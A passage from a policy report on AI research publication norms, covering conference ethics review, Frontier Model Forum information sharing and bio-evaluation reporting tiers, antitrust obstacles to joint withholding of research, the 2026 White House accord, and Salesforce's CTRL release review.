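NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers that lack it without reviewing them, but it does not require a separate section on broader impacts. Its Code of Ethics, first published in full in 2023, is closer to a publication norm. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that control their use, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. NeurIPS also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

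Under the code, authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, but a team that withholds something for safety may still be able to comply. A description of the source code can count, and authors who cannot share a dataset in the usual way may explain why. This partly solves one of the Partnership's hypothetical problems, in which a conference rejects a careful team for not sharing all its data.

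NeurIPS may penalize violations of the code by revoking a paper's published status, informing the author's employer, or giving the author's name to sister conferences. These penalties are serious, but under much of the code researchers need only "consider" a harm, and it is hard to prove that someone failed to do so.

ICML's 2026 form handles flags much as NeurIPS does, but ACL Rolling Review, which runs shared peer review for language-processing conferences, makes reviewers justify each flag, and ethics chairs assess it before ordering a full review. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* describe common kinds of mistaken flag, because too many flags waste reviewers' time and can delay valuable research. Requiring a reason is sensible because ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2022 received over 112 flagged papers with no explanation and sometimes struggled to identify the problem.

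USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer-security conferences, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. The four still have different requirements, so authors who dislike one conference's rules can submit to another. A coalition could help by getting venues to agree on a few common questions and on whether one venue may see another's ethics flags.

Venues can also publish a paper with a statement about its ethical problems. Prunkl and colleagues give the example of SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, which received a 2015 paper on internet censorship based on data collected through thousands of people's browsers without their consent. After long debate, the programme committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. This is a reasonable way to disown a research method while keeping the findings, but it would work poorly for a dangerous technique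 because the warning would draw readers' attention to it.

### What the 2022 joint report asked of organisers

Organisers can also influence researchers before they write anything. The 2022 report by CIFAR, the Partnership and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that conferences invite people affected by AI to speak, and cover their costs. This adds nothing to reviewers' already heavy workload, and a good talk might change a researcher's next project, whereas ethics review happens after the research is finished.

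It is hard to credit the joint report with any particular reform. NeurIPS held an open discussion of its ethics review in November 2022, and in 2023 it recruited ethics reviewers through an open call. The call attracted 396 people, compared with 128 reviewers the year before, and brought in people the chairs did not already know. This is in the spirit of the joint report, but the chairs' published accounts of the two years do not mention the report. Recruiting more volunteers also does not solve the problem of payment.

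### The open letter to Springer

A campaign can demand a refusal to publish a whole kind of research, which neither a checklist nor a speaker provides. In May 2020 a university announced that Springer would soon publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. In June a large group of researchers and other experts asked Springer in an open letter to withdraw its offer to publish the paper. They also asked it to condemn the use of criminal-justice statistics to predict criminality and to admit its part in encouraging such work. They asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

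Springer replied that it had considered the paper only for a conference and the associated book series, and had rejected it. The campaigners got what they wanted on this paper, though Springer's reply left unclear whether their letter had influenced the decision. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute concluded that publishers need several filters and more varied editorial boards, so that someone inside would notice such a paper before outsiders had to protest.

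The letter had some advantages over a conference's review. Its signatories did not have to wait for a committee, and they could say outright that the research's aim was unacceptable. NeurIPS is equally blunt about lethal weapons and illegal activity, but it only strongly discourages work that could deny people their rights.

A letter works best when outsiders can see from a press release what is wrong with the research. It is much less suitable for a technique that is dangerous because it works, since a public protest would advertise the technique. A letter also doesn't establish a procedure for handling similar papers, so the next one needs another letter or an alert reviewer. A coalition could use both approaches by supporting a campaign to establish that a research aim is unacceptable, then asking venues to add that subject to their searches.

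### Too many papers, too few reviewers

Ethics review competes for attention with ordinary peer review, which is already struggling. Valid submissions to the NeurIPS main track more than doubled, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. In *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, Koniusz, Chen and colleagues (2025) warned that late reviews, poor reviews and bad communication together threatened the conference's sustainability.

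Preprints have multiplied too. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields, limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Its moderators had been seeing more thin, narrow papers. The cap may spare them some work, but it does little to keep out harmful papers, because a submitter can still use one of the two monthly submissions for one. A laboratory with 50 researchers can also still post 100 papers a month.

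Finding enough ethics specialists may be easier than choosing the papers they should review. In 2023, reviewers flagged 3.2 per cent of main-track papers. At that rate, about 690 of 21,575 papers would need ethics review. NeurIPS's *Call for Ethics Reviewers* (2026) asks each volunteer to read up to five papers, so two reviews per paper would take about 276 people if each read five. NeurIPS found more than that in 2023. Giving all 21,575 papers two ethics reviews would take about 8,600 people, which is not feasible. Ethics review therefore depends on ordinary reviewers to flag the right few hundred papers, but they have the least time for it and disagree about what to flag.

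Conference organisers appear willing to enforce an unpopular rule on a large scale if software can find the likely violations. According to NeurIPS's June 2026 newsletter, the chairs of its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used a commercial detector to enforce a policy on AI-written text. After checking for false positives, they decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4 per cent, without review and to request evidence of substantial human involvement for another 123.

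A language model could similarly read every submission and list those whose methods imitate real people, find software flaws or make some risky activity much cheaper. The chairs would have to run it themselves, because NeurIPS forbids reviewers to show submissions to any model it has not approved. They should use the list only to choose which papers the ethics reviewers read, since it will contain mistakes and authors deserve a human judgement. Authors' answers about harms are also less informative now that a model can write a plausible paragraph in seconds. Reviewers would learn more from a figure that authors have to measure, such as the cost of using the method.

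## Agreements among competing companies on sharing and withholding research

Conferences can judge only the work that researchers submit, and companies never submit some of their most valuable research. The companies would have to agree among themselves on any shared rule for that research.

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, made an early attempt by issuing joint recommendations called *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models*. They urged developers to publish and enforce terms of use, test models for harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses, seek advice from people with varied backgrounds, and tell the public what they had learned about safety and misuse. The last recommendation is a publication norm, though it calls for more openness. The companies didn't address the harder question of when to withhold a research method. Their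 advice also suited their own businesses, since a company can ban a spammer from a model it runs behind an interface but not from one that people can download.

### Companies alone, or companies with outsiders

The main company-only body is the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must have the expertise and resources to develop the most advanced models or deploy them at scale, a track record on safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The first condition excludes most universities and advocacy groups. The report lists six board members, one from each company, so outsiders have no seats, unlike on the Partnership on AI's board.

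Companies can discuss some research more easily when outsiders are excluded. Suppose one company discovers a prompt that gets almost any language model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It can give the exact prompt to engineers at five rivals, who can start blocking it that day. In a mixed coalition, it would also have to decide whether to tell academics and campaigners, most of whom couldn't fix anything. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, says that a company's lawyers and press officers might let other laboratories see sensitive safety research that they would not want the public to see. This helps if the research would otherwise not be shared at all. But the company may also use the private channel for work it would otherwise have published, because approval is easier to get.

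A mixed body's rules are also more likely to seem legitimate to conferences and the public, because it includes people whose interests differ from the companies'. Its outside members would notice if a discussion of safety turned into a discussion of launch dates. The Forum does hold working groups with external biosafety experts, and the AI Safety Fund, which it now manages, has awarded more than $9 million to 23 recipients. But the experts have no vote, and the companies can ignore their advice.

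### What the Forum's members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as the methods of somebody trying to steal or tamper with a model
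- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons, attack computers or act autonomously

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in its information sharing, and they may use what they learn only for certain purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Forum issued in May 2026, lists nine such purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and safety research. The restriction matters most for dangerous capabilities. A company that warns its rivals that a new model can break into networks also reveals that such a model is possible, and perhaps hints at how to build one. The rivals are allowed to use the warning to prepare defences but not to copy the ability, but this rule is hard to enforce once their engineers have read the warning.

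In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and cybersecurity that could be used for good or harm. Three months later, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. The claim is plausible, but the Forum gives no count of warnings sent or flaws fixed, and no example that an outsider could check. Although confidentiality is a good reason to omit the details, it only weakly justifies omitting the totals.

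The Forum planned to try sharing information with other developers of advanced models. That would be more useful than another round of sharing among the same six companies, because a jailbreak may also work on the models of companies that have not been told about it.

The May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and flows in every direction. Incident reporting means notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, generally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and repairing the fault. With the nerve-agent prompt, the company would share information by warning its rivals, report an incident by telling the government if somebody had used the prompt to cause harm, and respond by blocking the prompt.

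The Forum wants to keep sharing separate from reporting because companies will share less if every message might create a legal duty to report. This is a good argument, but it also suits the Forum's members, who are among the companies that would have to report. The brief also recommends precise definitions of an incident, written with the members' input. A regulator could accept the separation and still require companies to report serious incidents, whether or not they had already told their rivals.

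### Where private sharing meets publication

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers sharing threats in private, but the Forum's account of it includes no rule on whether or when members should publish them. A company could tell all its rivals about the nerve-agent prompt, then publish it the next day, in a year or never. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 23 issue briefs and technical reports up to July 2026. Judging by their titles, only one is mainly about what developers should make public.

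Private sharing affects publication when a company warns its rivals in advance. The Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. Such a warning is coordinated disclosure if it arrives early enough for the flaw to be fixed. The Forum is well placed to arrange this because its members employ the people who can fix the models. It does not report how much notice the researchers got.

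A private channel can also carry material too sensitive to publish. The Frontier Model Forum hopes to distribute such tools more widely. One grantee of its fund wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons, and publication was awaiting a review for information hazards. Experts also review the Forum's own cybersecurity publications before release, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

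The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the only brief that comes close to a publication norm. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm and sorts the results by who should see them.

| Audience | What they would usually see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
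| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and analysis, ways the testers improved the model's performance |
| Those responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test data |

The Partnership on AI kept the usual default, which is that researchers publish unless they have a good reason not to. The Forum reverses it and would widen access only with high confidence that doing so creates no hazard. This is defensible for biological weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic. Applied to machine learning in general, it would keep many harmless papers private, because authors can seldom be so confident.

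Under the brief, a developer would normally name the models it tested, but not if the results pointed to a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. The public would therefore see reassuring results more often than alarming ones. Withholding names could also fail to hide the bad results. If people know which ten models a laboratory tested and it names only eight, they can easily work out which two did badly.

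The brief reports a better idea from some experts, who want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Outsiders most need to check that kind of claim. Another weakness is that the Forum gives both commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse as reasons for keeping training data private. A company that followed the brief could withhold the data without revealing which reason had persuaded it.

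### Why an agreement to withhold research may be unlawful

A company can generally keep its own research secret, but agreeing with its rivals to do so is legally riskier. The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

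An agreement to withhold research could harm competition because small companies learn from what large ones publish. Its members would also stop competing for researchers who want to publish. If they also delayed products, customers would have fewer to choose from. A vote among five laboratories in which the losers abide by the result may be a good remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it is also an agreement among competitors to restrict what each may do.

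A safety motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the case may prevent agencies from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety. Another says industries have long used safety to justify standards that kept competitors out. An article in ProMarket similarly warns that the coalition of companies using Claude Mythos for defence must not become a front for a cartel.

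A narrow rule about publishing is probably easier to defend under antitrust law than a rule about products. If companies agree to delay publishing one dangerous passage of a paper for 90 days, each can still sell whatever it likes. But a company that misjudges what the law allows may face lawsuits for three times the damage it caused. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare argues that perceived legal risk alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating.

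It is hard to measure how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Antitrust worries may explain this limit, but so might reluctance to show a rival an unreleased product. The law has also become less clear. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) notes that the government withdrew its guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce antitrust law, have since asked for views on new ones.

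A coalition can lower the legal risk by making recommendations that each company is free to reject, as the Partnership on AI did in 2021. But this freedom also makes the recommendations weaker, because a company can ignore them while its rivals bear the disadvantages of caution.

### Exemptions proposed in 2026

The U.S. Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and this exemption could serve as a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft AI bill would extend the act through the 2035 fiscal year. The act is less helpful for sharing information about other kinds of threats, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a virus.

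Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to fill this gap with the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July according to AIP's page on the bill (2026). One of their main concerns was distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office says the bill would create an "affirmative defense". If sued, companies could defend themselves by showing that they had worked together in good faith and only to address a defined AI security risk. Senator Banks's office (2026) stressed that price-fixing and monopolisation would remain illegal.

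PolicyRisk's summary of the bill suggests that it would cover agreements on information exchange and on limited delays or restrictions. That would make it the closest thing to legal permission for rivals to withhold research together. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or security. But the bill would protect the notices from public disclosure, so the public might never learn that companies had agreed to withhold research. A better version would make the existence and duration of each agreement public and keep only the dangerous details secret.

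Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. The bill would do little about many of the harms that publication norms were meant to address. A related amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June defines the covered risks as including substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons. The doctoral student's cheap face-swapping method would probably not qualify, even though fraud and forged pornography do real damage. The amendment also requires that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the use serve any other purpose, which is a hard test to meet for a company whose secrecy also protects its profits.

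Some companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that requested safety regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A company could sincerely make both requests, since it may want rules for everyone and still fear a lawsuit until they arrive. But a broad exemption would give the largest companies considerable power over everyone else.

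The narrow version got further. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured it in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. In September, however, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation by the end of the year. Congress does not appear to have enacted an AI-specific exemption by early December.

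Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for modest agreements. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, and several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not have to wait for an exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

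A coalition could therefore submit a specific rule for review now. For example, members might delay publishing the details of a defined class of attack for up to 90 days while defenders prepare. Membership would be open to any developer, and there would be a public notice at the end of the delay. A favourable review letter would not stop private lawsuits, but it would show that the companies had sought review before acting.

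Export-control law is also an obstacle to sharing. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Because the Forum has a policy against lobbying, he did not request an exemption.

### Discoveries that could speed up rivals

Since about 2023, companies have increasingly worried that publishing algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of methods that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, would help competitors build more powerful models. Publishing these methods can also increase the number of groups able to build a dangerous model. As a hypothetical example, suppose that training a model capable of designing weapons costs $100 million and five groups can afford it. If a newly published method cuts the cost to $25 million, which 30 groups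 can afford, someone would have to watch 25 more groups.

Secrecy is also meant to avoid speeding up rivals. A faster rival might leave every company less time for safety work, even if no criminal ever uses the method. Coordinated disclosure doesn't address this problem, because no patch can undo a competitor's faster progress.

Such knowledge is hard to keep secret. A trained model is a file that a company can lock away, but an insight may be spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains. Someone can pass it on in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways an insight could leak and proposes five levels of security, each designed to resist a more capable adversary than the last.

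The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification and controls on insiders. The top two, meant to defend against highly capable states, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff and limits on travel, remote work and communication. The main principle at every level is to let fewer people see the whole method. This makes review less effective, because a colleague who has seen only one part of a method is less likely to notice what the whole could do.

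Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection. A publication norm would have to settle that question, which is urgent because the higher levels of protection are so burdensome. A company could start with the usual pre-publication review questions, but it should also ask what outsiders need the method for. If a training technique made a model's reasoning harder to read, researchers who monitor models would need to know about it, even if the technique was valuable to a competitor.

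Secrecy can also weaken outside checks on a company. For example, an independent evaluator with access to a company's internal data might find that AI is greatly speeding up the company's research, but the company might remove most of the supporting evidence from the report before publication because it could help rivals. This could easily happen, since Reuters has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

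The company's reason could be genuine, because rivals could use detailed evidence of what speeds up research to decide where to invest. Readers would still learn the evaluator's conclusion, which is far better than learning nothing, but they would have to take it on trust. They could not tell whether the company was guarding against danger or protecting its lead.

Companies could allow more scrutiny without revealing useful details to rivals. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, could read the redacted evidence and publish a judgement on whether it supports the conclusion. The company could also list the kinds of material it removed and set a date for reconsidering each redaction, since there would be little reason to keep hiding a method once rivals had published it.

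Each company already has a commercial reason to keep valuable methods secret and can lawfully do so without an agreement with its competitors. A coalition would add more by agreeing on a minimum that each must disclose. That would also help with any joint slowdown. According to a later Lawfare article, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but verifying this would require seeing some of the research activity that companies want to hide.

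### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no mechanism for enforcing it. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign.

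In early December the companies set a deadline of the end of the month for hiring auditors and forming internal safety teams, and of 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards in place, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had separately been working together on safety since the summer. The reported terms of the accord, its deadlines and this collaboration do not commit any company to publish or share its findings.

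This is a serious omission in the plan for auditors. A company could fulfil all the reported promises by sending a critical audit only to its own board. The January standards could settle, before the first disagreement, what auditors may publish. At a minimum, each auditor should be free to publish its conclusions and a description of whatever the company has removed. Ferguson is a vice-chair of the government task force that agreed the deadlines, so the companies could also ask him there how far competition law lets them adopt that rule together.

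## Measuring whether a coalition has changed what researchers do

Anyone who knows the accord's deadlines can ask in February 2027 whether a company has hired its auditors. It is much harder to tell whether a coalition that only makes recommendations has changed anything, because a laboratory can follow them without saying so, or do the same things for other reasons.

A coalition can succeed at four levels: it produces guidance, organisations adopt it, researchers change what they release, and less harm follows. Each level is harder to show than the one before, mainly because conferences and companies were changing their own practices in the same years.

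| Test | Evidence that would count | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition produced guidance | Dated documents, with later versions that draw on experience | Guidance that already existed |
| Organisations adopted it | A policy that names the guidance or copies something distinctive from it | The organisation's earlier policy, and those of similar non-members |
| Researchers changed what they released | Release plans from before and after the advice | Similar work at laboratories that got no advice |
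| Harm fell | Fewer or less serious cases of misuse that relied on published research | Misuse of similar techniques that researchers released freely |

### Why the comparisons matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coalition's members withheld the code for 10 per cent of their risky papers before it issued guidance and 30 per cent afterwards, while similar laboratories outside the coalition went from 10 to 25 per cent. The guidance can explain only about 5 of the 20 percentage points by which the members' rate rose, because the rest of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

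Even those 5 points could be due to chance, because with 100 papers from each group in each period, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 900 papers in each sample. Wasil and colleagues expected a company's review board to fully examine only three to ten decisions a year, so a coalition of ten companies would need at least nine years to collect that many.

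The comparison can also overstate or understate the coalition's effect. Laboratories that were already becoming more careful may be the most likely to join, which would make the coalition look more effective than it is. But outsiders may imitate members, as AI21 Labs did when it matched the public version of GPT-2. In that case the guidance would have influenced both groups, and the 5 points would understate its effect.

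An easier method for a coalition that advises on individual releases is to ask the laboratory, before giving any advice, to write down what it plans to release, when and to whom, and later compare the plan with what the laboratory did. Any difference would show that the laboratory changed its plan, though it might have done so without advice. If more laboratories ask for help than the staff can handle, the coalition could choose among them by lot and use those it didn't advise as a fair comparison group.

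Harm is the hardest thing to measure. The best evidence of misuse is often in companies' private records, while outsiders mostly rely on patchy incident databases, old or heavily summarised chat data, and their own tests of public models. A change in harm can also have other causes. If the doctoral student restricts her face-swapping code and bank fraud then falls, the reason may be that banks have stopped identifying customers by video. It is more practical to check whether defenders finished anything useful during a delay. The DNA makers, for example, had patches for their screening software before Microsoft's researchers published.

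### Guidance without a second edition

Much of the guidance in the Partnership on AI's white paper drew on earlier proposals, and NeurIPS had announced its checklist about six weeks before the paper came out. The Partnership's main contribution was therefore to bring the ideas together and address them to particular groups.

The Partnership on AI did much less to revise its recommendations. In the white paper, it asked for feedback to inform "future iterations", hoped to cover more groups later, and wanted the recommendations updated as people learned about their effectiveness and drawbacks. In July 2026 it was still offering the 2021 text. Its programme page, as it stood in September, had the white paper as its main product and called the accompanying resources "works-in-progress". The Partnership on AI also acknowledged there that its guide for researchers lacked a classification of possible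 harms. The page described the NeurIPS requirement for broader impact statements as recent, although the conference dropped it in 2021.

The Partnership continued related work. It helped write the 2022 report for conference organisers, and its 2023 guidance on deploying models addressed a problem that the white paper had left open. But neither document revises the six recommendations or shows laboratories which of them proved worth the effort.

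One reason may be that nobody had the job of finding out. In 2020 the Partnership advertised a fellowship of six to 12 months on publication norms. The job notice, Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, names poor coordination and a lack of resources as the main obstacles to responsible publication. The fellow would interview researchers, run focus groups and study other fields to learn what stood in the way of better practices and what might help. Both questions were sensible, but neither covered how common the practices already were. The same interviews could have established this with little extra work, and the Partnership could have repeated them in 2022 or 2023.

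### Looking for adopters

Few, if any, companies, universities or conferences appear to have publicly named the white paper as the basis for their own rules. Some may still have used it. Companies rarely publish their internal review procedures, and a research manager could have borrowed a few questions from the paper without telling anyone.

Citations are easier to find but are weaker evidence that researchers have changed what they do. Srikumar and colleagues built on the white paper in 2022, but several of them had also worked on the white paper. A citation by someone uninvolved would show that the paper had reached beyond its contributors, but not that the person's laboratory had changed its rules. The most convincing citation would accompany a new rule in an organisation's policy document.

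Similarity between an institution's rules and a coalition's recommendations is also weak evidence of influence. NeurIPS was already sending papers to ethics reviewers in 2020, and Stanford began its review of grant proposals the same year, so the later white paper cannot have caused either. A shared rule is better evidence if it is unusual. For example, if a later conference policy contained the white paper's rule that researchers with larger contributions should think harder about the consequences, the Partnership would be a likely source.

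*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a January 2023 report on machine-written propaganda, describes norms for sharing data and releasing models as still in flux. It suggests that new norms might require an organisation like the Partnership on AI for researchers who work on language. This reflects well on the Partnership as a type of organisation, but it also suggests that specialists did not think the white paper's recommendations, then 20 months old, had settled how laboratories should release language models.

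The Partnership on AI may also have influenced research through the people it hired. Deborah Raji was a research fellow there in 2019, according to its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). She later helped organise the Partnership's NeurIPS workshop in 2020 and co-wrote the account of the conference's 2021 ethics review. The fellowship may have shaped that work, or the Partnership may have hired someone who would have done it anyway. Asking a few dozen such people what they took from the programme would begin to answer the question, though people often remember poorly where they got an idea.

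### What the advice changed about CTRL

The best-documented case of the Partnership advising on a release is CTRL, a language model that Salesforce published in September 2019. Users could steer its writing with short codes for a subject or style, such as "Horror" or "Reviews". CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding and released about two months later.

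*CTRL* (2019) reports that experts from the Partnership reviewed the model before its release and that the team considered how people might misuse it. Salesforce then released every CTRL model it had trained, with a code of conduct and an email address where users could report what they were doing with the models. The team acknowledged that the code had no legal force but hoped it would make users think.

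The Partnership's influence is easiest to see in the instructions that came with the software for *Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). The instructions list seven questions from an early draft of the Partnership's work, including who would use the research, how much expertise it would take, how people had misused similar work, and which groups the new research might harm. Another, which the Partnership still recommends, is how a science-fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story. The instructions also point users to the Partnership's project on documenting machine-learning systems.

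The advice changed the questions Salesforce asked itself and what it asked of its users, but there is no public evidence that it changed what Salesforce released. The code of conduct followed two existing ethical licences, and the team drew its method of imagining misuse from research on responsible innovation. Salesforce kept the training data private, but it gave no safety reason for this and offered tips and scripts for collecting similar data.

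*Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, Salesforce's announcement, credits both the Partnership's experts and outside members of the company's own Ethical Use Advisory Council. Even if the company had changed its plans, an outsider could not have told which group persuaded it. A short note of its plans, written before each consultation, would have helped.

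The model also became easier to use after the review. Within about two weeks, the team had made it run on cheaper graphics processors and published code for training it further on a user's own data. In October it became available through Hugging Face's popular software library. These changes helped honest researchers, but they also reduced the expertise a user would need, which the Partnership had asked about. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had used further training to adapt GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Salesforce's accounts don't mention a second review for these additions. A coalition that advises on a release should therefore ask about planned updates, and ask to see any that make the system much easier to adapt.

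OpenAI was working with the Partnership on the same project when it made the opposite choice about GPT-2. Both decisions fit the Partnership's guidance, which offered questions to consider but no rule about the answers. But the Brown students' copy had already weakened the case for withholding GPT-2, and the release of CTRL weakened it further. Two organisations can each review a release carefully and still undercut each other, which was the problem the Partnership wanted to solve. The Partnership could at least have asked both teams to explain their decisions to each other before either acted.

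Solaiman and colleagues mention another early trial, in which Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a steering committee from the Partnership to help design the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises manipulated video. The trial shows that large companies were willing to take the Partnership's advice on a project that could help defenders. It is weaker evidence about publication norms, because a company gives up much less by sponsoring a contest than by delaying its own research.

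### Rival explanations for a fall in openness

AI companies may become more secretive for commercial reasons, so a coalition could be wrong to count growing secrecy as a sign that they have become more careful. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that leading companies were telling employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could continue to publish. Semafor attributed the change to the race to make money from AI after the release of ChatGPT. In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that the industry was withholding key information.

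The timing suggests that commercial competition was the main cause. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 18 months after the white paper, gave companies that feared competitors a new reason to publish less. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 also mentioned competitive advantage twice as often as security or the spread of dangerous abilities.

The kinds of research that companies stopped publishing would be better evidence of their motives. If they were worried about misuse, they would mostly stop publishing code for imitating people or attacking computers, and would still publish harmless ways to train models more cheaply. If they were protecting profits, they would stop publishing the cheaper training methods first, and would still publish risky work that gave rivals no advantage. A researcher could sort several years of each company's papers by subject and see which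 kind had declined more. Methods that are both valuable and dangerous would need a separate group.

Openness can have commercial motives too. The Partnership notes that a company may release free software so that others build on it, which gives the company an early lead. A change in how much a company publishes therefore does not necessarily show whether it has accepted or rejected the norm.

Many young companies may publish little to begin with. *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 bioRxiv preprint, covers start-ups valued at over $1 billion. If a start-up has never published much, there is no earlier period to compare with, so a lack of papers can't show that a coalition's guidance worked. Recommendations about papers and peer review also will not apply to much of what such a company does. A coalition would learn more about these companies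 by tracking product launches, downloadable models and technical blog posts.

### Access Now's resignation

The strongest public criticism of the Partnership's influence on companies came from one of its members, the international digital-rights organisation Access Now. Access Now joined in 2019 and said in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it looked forward to helping establish good practices and ways to hold organisations accountable. It also warned that ethical principles were only a first step, and that enforcement and new binding safeguards had to follow.

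Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it said civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also thought members disagreed too much to produce anything useful to its priorities, which included a ban on face recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance.

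The last complaint is partly about policy. The Partnership took no position on face recognition, and a body that includes both sellers of the technology and campaigners for a ban will struggle to take one. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) points out that Amazon and Microsoft were well-known sellers, while members such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International had led or supported campaigns for bans. The complaint about companies' attitudes matters more here, because it comes from an organisation that had spent about a year in the Partnership and hoped to see change.

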